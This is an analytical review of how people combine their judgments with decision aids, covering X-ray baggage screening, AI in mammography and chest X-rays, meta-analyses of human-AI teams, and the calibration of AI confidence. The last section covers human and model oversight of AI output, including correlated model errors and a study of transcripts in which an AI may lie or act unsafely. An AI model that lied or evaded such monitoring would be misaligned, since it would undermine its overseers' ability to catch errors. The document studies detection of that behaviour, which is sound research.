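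*Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, contains a hint that frames raise d'H. In their experiment, 120 students used an aid that framed suspected guns and knives. The aid's d' was 1.27, and the students averaged 2.23 with it. The paper does not report the students' sensitivity without the aid, but similar students averaged 1.63 in the pre-test of the 2019 study. If these students were equally sensitive, they could have reached at most 1.93 with a yes-or-no aid, and only 2.07 even if the aid had shared all its evidence. To reach 2.23 with a yes-or-no aid, they would have needed a d'H of about 2.0. Different images or longer viewing times could also explain the excess. An experiment could settle the matter by comparing a frame with a bare verdict from the same aid.

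The same experiment showed that a frame can impair performance. In each harmless bag that triggered a false alarm, the frame surrounded either an object that resembled a weapon or one that plainly did not. The students' d' was 2.14 with the first kind of frame and 2.57 with the second, although the aid's hit and false alarm rates were identical. Operators have little chance to correct an aid that errs on the same objects as people do. A written explanation of why the aid failed did not improve the students' d'.

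A frame can also draw attention away from a different threat. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of 99 certified screeners who used a simulated explosives aid. For some screeners, some or all of the aid's false alarms framed a harmless object in a bag that also held a gun or knife. Across conditions, these screeners missed about 8 percentage points more knives than those whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. The aid flagged 75% of bombs and the screeners found at least 90%, so they must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. Since nobody worked without the aid, the experiment cannot show how much it added. The aid's overall effect depends on the mix of threats, because the frame may raise d'H for bombs while lowering it for knives.

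### Three alarm formats in a simulated subway

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested three alarm formats at each of three levels of reliability in a simulated subway checkpoint. A binary alarm reported "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. An automated format hid every bag that the aid judged safe, and the operator checked the rest. Each participant used all three formats at one level of reliability. Of the bags, 30% contained a forbidden item.

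Zhou puts the participants' own d' at roughly 2 but reports no measurement. The best values below assume that figure and the conditions of the first table.

| Aid's reliability | Aid's d' | Pair's d', binary alarm | Best d'eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Zhou compares the pair with the aid alone and reports gains of about 70%, 41% and 11%, with the largest gain for the weakest aid. Compared with an operator whose d' is 2, however, the pair did slightly worse with the weakest aid and gained most from the strongest. Results this close to the best possible would be unusual for people using an aid. Zhou's aid drew a red rectangle around suspicious items, which may have raised d'H, or the participants may have been better than Zhou assumed.

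The experiment had only 18 participants, six at each level of reliability. The 95% interval around a difference between two formats at one level, calculated from the published analysis, is about ±0.6. A perfect operator with d' = 2 would gain only 0.1 to 0.3 from seeing all of the aid's evidence instead of a yes or no. Detecting the largest of these gains reliably would take about 40 people at each level. Zhou recommends the graded alarm for less reliable aids, but the two formats did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability.

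The one difference large enough to detect was with the 90% aid, where d' was 1.87 with the graded alarm, about 1 lower than with the binary alarm and well below the aid's own 2.56. An ideal operator could ignore the grades, so the extra messages must have confused people or led them to overrule good advice. Six graduate students are too few to base a design on, though. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which tends to raise the pair's scores, and does not explain why two more of the 21 recruits are missing.

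Zhou left the automated format out of the d' comparison because it hides part of the image set. At 70% reliability it would hide nine of every 30 forbidden items, and participants called it unacceptable. Participants with the 90% aid rated the automated format highest for trust, although most differences between formats were not significant.

### Alarms at real checkpoints

At most airports with an explosives aid for cabin bags, screeners cannot override its alarms. CASRA reported in 2021 that most countries send every bag with an alarm straight to a second search. Some countries let the screener inspect the marked area and clear the bag on screen, which avoids some searches when the aid raises many false alarms. In the United States, screeners of checked baggage also resolve alarms on screen, under a government protocol described by the National Academies.

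None of these studies measured how often screeners clear correct alarms at a working checkpoint. In the simulator, they cleared 42% to 54% of correct alarms for hidden bombs and about half for bare explosives. The rate may be higher at a checkpoint, where fewer alarms are true. In the 2020 experiment, screeners acted on 48% of alarms when half were true, but on only about 30% when 30% were true. At a checkpoint, only one or two bags in a hundred contain a simulated explosive, even counting test images and covert tests. At 1.5%, only 6% of alarms would be true for an aid with a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. But screeners know that supervisors record their responses to test images, which could make them more careful.

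Newer scanners that use computed tomography (CT) to build a three-dimensional (3D) image should produce fewer false alarms. With 80% hits and 5% false alarms, about 20% of alarms would be true at the same rate of test items. But better images may not improve the screener's own judgment much. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019), observations at airports with 3D scanners suggest that screeners still have trouble telling explosives from harmless organic material.

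The latest aids also mark guns and knives, which trained screeners already detect well. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of how these aids affect where airport screeners look and how long they look at a threat. CASRA was still analysing the data in June 2025. Eye tracking could help distinguish a change in how screeners search, which alters d'H, from a change in their willingness to reject a bag.

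## Reading medical images with computer detection

Like a baggage screener, a radiologist reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) must find anything suspicious and then judge it. Answering "signal" here means recalling the woman for more tests. Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and 100% minus the false alarm rate "specificity". The figures below are converted to hit and false alarm rates, so that "sensitivity" still means d'.

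### Rare cancers

Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer, and rarity alone makes people miss more targets. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reviews a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Trained readers also missed 30% of known cancers when researchers added those mammograms to a clinic's ordinary work.

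People who seldom find a target are usually thought to miss more of them for two reasons, which affect different variables of d'eff. They stop searching sooner, so they never look at some of the targets, and d'H falls. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, which raises their cutoff. An aid that marks suspicious spots could help with both problems, but when disease is rare, most of its marks are false, as are most collision warnings.

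### Marks before or after the reader's own search

Kunar tested whether it matters when the reader sees the marks. In each of two experiments, 20 volunteers without medical training learned to recognise cancers and then judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer, under each of two conditions. The aid drew a red box in the right place on 60 of the 100 images with cancer, drew it in the wrong place on 20, and drew no box on the other 20. It also drew a box on 225 of the 900 healthy images. If any box on an image with cancer counts as a hit, the aid had 80% hits and 25% false alarms, which gives a d' of about 1.5.

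In the first experiment, the boxes appeared either with the image or only if the volunteer asked for them after giving an answer. Volunteers asked on 34% of images. When they had to ask, they missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

In the second experiment, the volunteers in one condition always searched alone, answered, saw the boxes and answered again. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires radiologists to use this order. Volunteers missed 21% of cancers this way and 29% with automatic boxes, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The second answer took only about half a second, so they did not search the image again. More likely, they changed their minds because they assumed the aid had detected something they had missed.

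Searching first also led volunteers to miss more cancers when the box was in the right place. They missed 11%, compared with 6% when the box had been there from the start. Kunar suggests that people stuck to their first answer. Eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues also suggests that readers who know marks are coming look at less of the image on their first pass.

Which order is better overall depends on how often the aid is right. The second and last rows of the table are calculated by assuming that the published averages give equal weight to the three kinds of cancer image, as Kunar's statistical test does.

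| Cancer images | Share of cancers | Missed, automatic boxes | Missed, own search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the cancer | 60% | 6% | 11% |
| Box elsewhere or no box | 40% | 40% | 26% |
| Published average | | 29% | 21% |
| All cancers at their true rates | 100% | 20% | 17% |

At the true rates, the advantage of searching first shrinks from eight percentage points to three. If false alarms are equal, that is a gain in d'eff of about 0.1, compared with 0.25 on the published averages. Kunar recommends searching first as the default for all clinics. But if the miss rates in the first two rows stayed the same, automatic boxes would lead to fewer misses with any aid that correctly marked more than about 74% of cancers. People would probably rely more on a better aid, so the exact figure is uncertain. The volunteers were also novices looking for copies of only four cancers.

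### Sorting trials by whether the aid was right

Kunar found that d' was highest with correct marks, lower with no marks and lowest with incorrect marks. Whether people searched before seeing the marks made no overall difference to d', which puzzled Kunar because searching first had reduced misses without adding false alarms.

None of these values is d'eff. A correct aid marks the cancer and leaves a healthy image unmarked, so a d' for "correct" trials compares marked cancers with unmarked healthy images. Because the aid has already separated the two groups, it contributes part of this d', which leaves out the trials where the aid was wrong.

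An operator who copies this aid reports a cancer whenever there is a box. On trials where the aid is correct, the operator has 100% hits and no false alarms, which looks like infinite sensitivity. On trials where the aid is wrong, the operator reports a cancer in every healthy image and misses every cancer. Only pooling all the trials gives the right result. The operator reports a cancer in 80% of all images with cancer and 25% of all healthy images, so d'eff is 1.5, the same as d'A.

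To get d'eff for a real operator, an analyst combines the hit rates for the three kinds of cancer in the proportions 60, 20 and 20, and the false alarm rates for marked and unmarked healthy images in the proportions 25 and 75. The weights are shares within cancers or within healthy images, so they do not depend on how common cancer is. Prevalence affects d'eff only through the operator's search and cutoffs. The analyst finds the contingent cutoffs by comparing marked images with unmarked ones. This comparison is legitimate because the operator can see whether an image is marked, though not whether the mark is correct.

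### Early computer-aided mammography

In 1998, the FDA approved the first computer aids for mammography, which marked suspicious spots and left the decision to the radiologist. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues reported that experienced readers who saw an aid's output found fewer cancers than similar readers who did not. The difference was greatest for cancers that the aid had failed to mark correctly, which suggests that readers treated the lack of a mark as reassurance. The result shows how an aid's misses can do harm. But the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases in which the aid failed on half of the cancers, so a d'eff calculated from that set would reflect a much worse aid than the one in use.

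In clinic records, computer detection had little effect in either direction. Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, studied 1.6 million mammograms from 90 American centres, 25 of which used an aid. At centres that adopted an aid, the false alarm rate rose from 8.1% to 8.6% and the recall rate from 8.4% to 8.9%, while the hit rate did not change, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

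This could be a small loss of sensitivity, but it could equally be a slightly lower cutoff. If the hit rate was about 85%, lowering the cutoff enough to add half a percentage point to the false alarm rate would have raised the hit rate only to 85.7%. The study included 1,013 women with cancer whose mammograms had been read with an aid, too few to detect such a small change. If only the cutoff changed, d' stayed the same and the clinics found one more cancer for roughly every 140 additional recalls.

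A later study, also summarised by NEJM Clinician, compared digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009, 495,000 with an aid and 130,000 without one. The hit rates were between 85% and 87%, and the false alarm rates were between 8% and 9%.

### Calculating d'eff from published rates

Current AI systems read mammograms about as well as a single radiologist, or somewhat better. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the first radiologist to read each image had a hit rate of 68.6% and a false alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same false alarm rate, the AI system had a hit rate of 68.3%, so both had a d' of about 2.5. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. The table adds two invented outcomes for readers who see the system's verdict before deciding.

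| | Hits | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 43.7% | 4.8% | 1.51 |
| AI system alone | 54.1% | 5.7% | 1.68 |
| Reader with AI, invented outcome A | 55% | 4% | 1.88 |
| Reader with AI, invented outcome B | 55% | 8% | 1.53 |

For outcome A, z(0.55) is 0.13 and z(0.04) is −1.75, which gives a d'eff of 1.88. Meyer and Kuchar's quick formula gives a best possible value of about 2.1 for this pair if their evidence is independent, so efficiency would be about 80%. In outcome B the reader finds just as many cancers, but d'eff is almost the same as the reader's unaided d'. The reader has only become more willing to recall, and could have found the extra cancers without the aid. A clinic that counted only cancers found, or only recalls, could not tell the two outcomes apart.

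The British hit rates are much lower than the Norwegian ones, probably in part because the British study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers found long after the mammogram. A longer follow-up adds cancers that were hard or impossible to see on the mammogram, which lowers d' for both person and machine. Values of d' can therefore be compared across studies only if the studies define a signal in the same way.

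### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on current systems in practice comes from a Swedish randomised trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The system also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings, but the radiologists made the decisions.

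| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| d' of the whole procedure | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in d' is 0.22, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.43 calculated from the published intervals. A lower cutoff cannot explain it, because the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. If the standard procedure had reached 80.5% hits just by lowering its cutoff, its false alarm rate would have risen to about 2.6%, or 11 more false recalls per 1,000 women. In an interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the recall rate was slightly higher with AI (2.2% against 2.0%), but the false alarm rate was again 1.5% in both groups.

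The trial was designed to compare interval cancers, which appear after screening. Lund University reports 82 with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial still showed that AI screening was not substantially worse. Most of the improvement in the hit rate therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from a clear fall in missed cancers.

The table implies about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. The standard group therefore probably had about one more cancer per 1,000 that nobody had found by the end of the follow-up. Counting these as misses would lower that group's hit rate to about 63% and widen the gap in d' to about 0.5. Some of these cancers might never have caused illness, though, and finding those would not benefit the women. *European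 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the extra detections as a genuine gain because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

### Using AI to decide how many people read an image

Neither d' value in the MASAI table is the d'eff of one operator with an aid. In a tandem, the aid's report changes how the operator weighs the evidence. In MASAI, the score also determined which images a second radiologist read, and so how much evidence the clinic gathered. It would have had this second effect even if the radiologists never saw it.

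The hit rate of such an arrangement is again a mixture. If HA is the share of cancers that get the top score, H1 the hit rate of one reader and H2 that of two, then

hits = HA × H2 + (1 − HA) × H1

and false alarms follow the same pattern. This resembles the formula for contingent cutoffs, but there the same person with the same d'H makes both kinds of decision. Here two readers have more information than one, so the five variables of d'eff are not enough to describe the result.

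The arrangement saves so much work because few healthy images get the top score. In the Norwegian data, which used a similar scale from 1 to 10, about 80% of cancers and 9% of healthy images did. Suppose one reader finds 68.6% of cancers and two find 78%, with the same false alarm rate. If only images with the top score get two readers, the clinic finds 76% of cancers and keeps four fifths of the benefit of a second reader. If eight women in 1,000 have cancer, fewer than 10% of images need a second reader, and the number of readings falls by 45%. The European panel reports a reduction of 44% in MASAI. The calculation ignores that cancers with low scores are probably also harder for people to find, which would lower the hit rate of the single readers.

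Sorting images by score also changes the prevalence of cancer in each group. With these figures, one in 15 top-scored images contains a cancer, compared with about one in 560 of the rest. A radiologist who knows the score should use very different cutoffs for the two groups. Radiologists who read only low-scored images may also search them less thoroughly, as people in the laboratory did when targets became rare. MASAI's overall result includes any such effect, but we cannot tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the assignment of readers and how much from the marks.

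AI can also serve as an additional independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and the AI worked in parallel until a consensus meeting. The radiologists judged each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and a high enough AI score sent the case to the meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it.

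### Letting AI clear images alone

A clinic could save even more work by letting the AI system clear some images without a radiologist seeing them. As with the alarms-only pair in the control room, the pair's hit rate could not exceed the aid's. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects from existing radiologists' decisions and AI scores. In one American set of 119 cancer images and 271 healthy ones, the AI system was a weaker detector than the radiologists. The table uses a cutoff at which the AI system sent 85% of the cancer images and half of the healthy ones to radiologists.

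| | Hits | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read everything | 76.3% | 23.2% | 1.45 |
| AI clears images first, if evidence were independent | 64.9% | 11.6% | 1.58 |
| AI clears images first, from the actual scores | 69.7% | 11.8% | 1.70 |

Correlation helped this pair, but it did harm in the earlier alarms-only example, where it was the same for signals and noise. Here it was 0.40 for cancers and only 0.09 for healthy images. Radiologists would have missed many of the cancers that the AI cleared anyway, so clearing them added few missed cancers. The AI and the radiologists were mostly misled by different healthy images, so the AI still removed half of the false alarms. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that, in general, when AI clears images alone, agreement on diseased cases improves the result and agreement on healthy cases worsens it. The reverse is true when AI recalls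 patients alone.

Fewer cancers are found despite the higher d'. Mastrianni and colleagues assumed that radiologists would keep their old cutoff, but they consider this unlikely because disease would be more common among the remaining images. If radiologists lowered their cutoff in response, they would recover some of the lost hits.

### Chest X-rays with AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of a radiologist working with a graded aid, and it shares two researchers with the fact-checking experiment. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some cases with the X-ray only, some with an AI system's probabilities for possible abnormalities added, some with the patient's clinical history added, and some with both. The radiologists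 gave their own probabilities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI system had seen only the X-rays. Five experienced chest radiologists set the reference answers, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

The main measure of ability was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a diseased case gets a higher rating than a healthy one. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal variance for both kinds of case, this area equals Φ(d'/√2). The AI system scored 0.85 (a d' of about 1.47), better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions with radiologists' unaided judgments scored 0.88 (a d' of about 1.66). The radiologists therefore had information that the AI lacked, equivalent to adding an independent detector with a d' of about 0.8.

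They did not achieve this gain. With AI, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to its predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. Clinical history, in contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model in which radiologists make two mistakes. First, they give the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight (0.26), while giving their own judgment nearly full weight (0.88). For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20% and the AI adds independent evidence favouring one by 9 to 1. The correct combined estimate is 69%, but the model predicts 34%. In theory, this mistake alone would only reduce the benefit of AI.

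The harm comes from correlation neglect. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correctly combining the two would have lowered them. They treated a moderately high prediction as new evidence, but much of it came from the X-ray they had already examined. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only the low weight they give its predictions, and could make the double counting worse.

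Agarwal and colleagues gave the radiologists no feedback and judged their answers against expert opinion, not proven disease. They got similar results with several other definitions of a right answer. About 48% of the radiologists did better with AI, so the average result does not apply to all of them.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, taking into account the cost of the radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment, the best choice for many more patients would be a radiologist with AI.

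## AI models as the aid

People now ask language models to check facts, review code and forecast events, and the model is often much more accurate than the person asking. In theory, the person can then add little. If an aid with d' = 3 gives only yes-or-no answers, even an ideal operator with d' = 1 prevents almost no errors. If the model passes on all its evidence, the pair is right in 94.3% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the model alone, but this gain can disappear when the two rely on the same information. To improve on such a model's accuracy, a person needs an advantage these figures leave out, such as better knowledge of certain kinds of case or a way to tell which of the model's answers are doubtful.

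### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems the person made the final decision, so nearly all were tandems. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

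| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

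AI usually helped people, but people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The main exception was when people were better than the AI. One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%.

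For the reviews, an ideal pair with independent evidence would have been right 73.4% of the time, so combining their judgments could have gained almost nothing. For the birds, the same calculation gives 86%, and the participants did better than that. The bird task may have had more than two possible answers, which the calculation does not cover. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on each type of image, and someone who knows where an AI fails can gain more than we would predict from a single d' for each party. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

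Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

These experiments predate current models, and most did not use generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for only generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better in studies that divided the work between person and AI, but those studies may have differed in other ways. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers,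 so it too lags behind the newest models.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether an AI helps more when its confidence shows which of its answers are right. They measure this property, called metacognitive sensitivity, as the chance that the AI is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 means its confidence carries no information about which answers are right. In their experiment, 110 people watched dots of four colours for three seconds, named the most common colour and rated their own confidence. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could change their minds.

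Li and Steyvers also derived how accurate an ideal user would be. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, the person is right with probability h on every trial, and the AI's average confidence in right and wrong answers differs by d standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The person should follow the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than h. The pair's accuracy is then

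h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

with r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / d − d/2, where logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)]. The first term covers the answers the person keeps and the second the right answers they accept from the AI. The last column of the table applies this formula to each group.

| AI's accuracy | Quality of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
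|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With four equally accurate AIs, joint accuracy ranged from 67% to 78%. An AI that was right only 55% of the time helped as much as the best of the four, because people could see when to ignore it. People who know when their own answers are doubtful can do better than the d'eff formula predicts, so it is not an upper limit.

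In the normal model behind d'eff, an aid's sensitivity also determines the quality of its confidence. For an unbiased yes-or-no aid that is right 66% of the time, that confidence would score only 0.63. An AI whose confidence tracks its errors better than the normal model predicts could make even a weak operator useful. If an AI is right on 95% of cases, its operator is right on 55%, and the AI's confidence scores 0.76, the formula gives an accuracy gain of about 0.01 percentage points. If the confidence scores 0.99, accuracy rises to 96.9%.

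Actual models seem to be closer to the lower figure. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) reports 0.73 for a Sonnet model from Anthropic and 0.68 for Google's Gemini on AI safety tasks.

### Explanations and confidence labels

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no benefit from confidence values. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (right in 90% of those cases) or "somewhat" confident (right in 60%). For half of the missions, every student saw a display that explained how the aid had scored each vehicle.

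Here d' measures how well students told correct advice from incorrect advice, so a student who always followed the aid would score zero. The explanations raised d' from 1.81 to 2.15, but the confidence labels made almost no difference (1.98 with them and 1.99 without).

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. On Li and Steyvers's scale, the labels score 0.70, between the two least informative AIs in the table, and those two AIs produced almost the same joint accuracy. An ideal student could have used the labels to raise d' from 1.99 to about 2.16, a gain of about 0.17. The 95% interval around the observed difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from −0.31 to 0.29. This range includes the ideal gain, so the experiment could not have detected even a perfect use of the labels.

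The explanations let students check the aid's advice. If the aid had overlooked a patch of bad weather, for example, the display showed no symbol for it. Yet students rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations as without (73% against 72%). The improvement came from students accepting right advice more often (91% against 86%).

Good confidence values help only if people respond to them sensibly. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true, with verdicts from an AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. The more confident the AI was, the further people departed from its verdict, especially when it classified a statement as a lie. Adding human judgment either lowered the AI's performance or left it unchanged.

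Part of this may be due to how it was measured. If people answered on the same scale as the AI, someone who always answered near the middle would differ most from the AI when it was most confident. The social consequences of a false accusation may also have made people want more evidence of lying than the scoring justified.

### When to overrule the aid

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) shows how considering an aid's advice can make a person less accurate. In its example, the aid is right on 70% of problems and the person on 60%. The person accepts half of the advice, regardless of whether it is right, and solves the remaining problems in the time left, with only 40% accuracy. Overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55%, which is lower than either achieves alone.

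One objection is that people are more likely to accept good advice than bad. Lehner and colleagues reply that this assumes the weaker problem solver can judge the stronger one before working on the problem. Their reply is less convincing when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as when a person can test a program by running it.

A person with some ability to tell good advice from bad may still do worse than if they accepted all of it. If the person accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, but accepting everything would give 70%. Half of the rejected advice is right, and the person solves only 40% of the problems where they reject it. Overruling the aid helps only if the person is right more often than the aid in those cases.

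In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so an operator's rejections improve accuracy only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong. The table shows what this requires of an operator who catches half of the aid's errors.

| Aid is right | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Right answers the operator can reject before losing the gain | d' for telling right advice from wrong |
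|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 150 of 700 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 50 | 50 of 900 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 25 | 25 of 950 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 of 990 | 2.6 |

An operator who is less sensitive than the aid can still improve slightly on its decisions by overruling only its most obvious errors. But as the aid improves, an operator with the same skill at spotting errors should overrule it less often.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) proves related limits for yes-or-no decisions. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, as in probability matching, their expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's. Anyone who follows a 90% accurate AI in less than 80% of cases will be less than 90% accurate, because they override more than 20 answers in every 100, of which at most 10 were wrong.

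People can also benefit from knowing when they are likely to be wrong. In another of Lehner and colleagues' examples, the person decides in advance whether to solve a problem alone or accept the aid's answer unseen, and predicts their own success correctly 70% of the time. If this prediction takes no time and the person's errors are independent of the aid's, the pair is right on 74% of problems, even if the person knows nothing about where the aid fails.

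### Checking AI output with another model's help

When a person reviews one model's output with help from a second model, a flaw in the output is the signal, the second model is the aid and the person is the operator. If the aid and the operator miss the same flaws, their evidence is correlated, which reduces the possible gain from combining them. The aid's own d' also falls if it shares the blind spots of the model it checks.

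For example, suppose a checking model raises false alarms on 10% of sound outputs. It catches 80% of the flaws it would not have produced itself but only 20% of those it would have. If the second kind makes up 60% of all flaws, the model's overall hit rate is 44% and its d' is 1.1. A test that used only flaws of the first kind would put them at 80% and 2.1.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

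*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual figure for human forecasters. But the human figure comes from separate work, and measuring all errors against the same yes-or-no outcome inflates the correlation. Shi and colleagues compared people and models on the same questions and found an error correlation of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between a person and a model. A human checker therefore seems more likely than a second model to notice what the first model missed.

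*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which people and an AI system with web search checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, which probably inflates the combined accuracy slightly.

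Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a much smaller gain from the same approach. On questions about knowledge, long documents and deception, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people were right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

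Shi and colleagues, whose study shares several researchers with Xu's, collected 3,957 safety-related items, including transcripts in which an AI might be lying or taking unsafe actions. Three people voting without AI help were right on 62.5% of the items, and the Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. These similar scores are weak evidence of how people and AI compare in general, because the researchers kept only tasks on which AI models had scored below 70%.

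Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the model would have been right on 78.0% of items. This figure is a misleading guide to what combining them could achieve, though Shi and colleagues see it as a large opportunity. Two people who guess independently on yes-or-no questions would score 75% by this measure, although no rule for combining their answers could get them above 50%. If all the items were yes-or-no questions with normally distributed evidence, an error correlation of 0.41 would imply an evidence correlation of about 0.6. The best combination would then be right on about 66% of items, only half a percentage point above the model alone. The rules that Shi and colleagues tried did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better source alone. A rule that recognised the kinds of item on which people do better than the model could gain more.

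The three studies also tested ways of helping people before they answered. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Study | What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | two possible answers with reasons | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
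| Shi and colleagues | three possible answers with reasons | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | smaller questions, mostly answered already | +11.5 | −14.4 |

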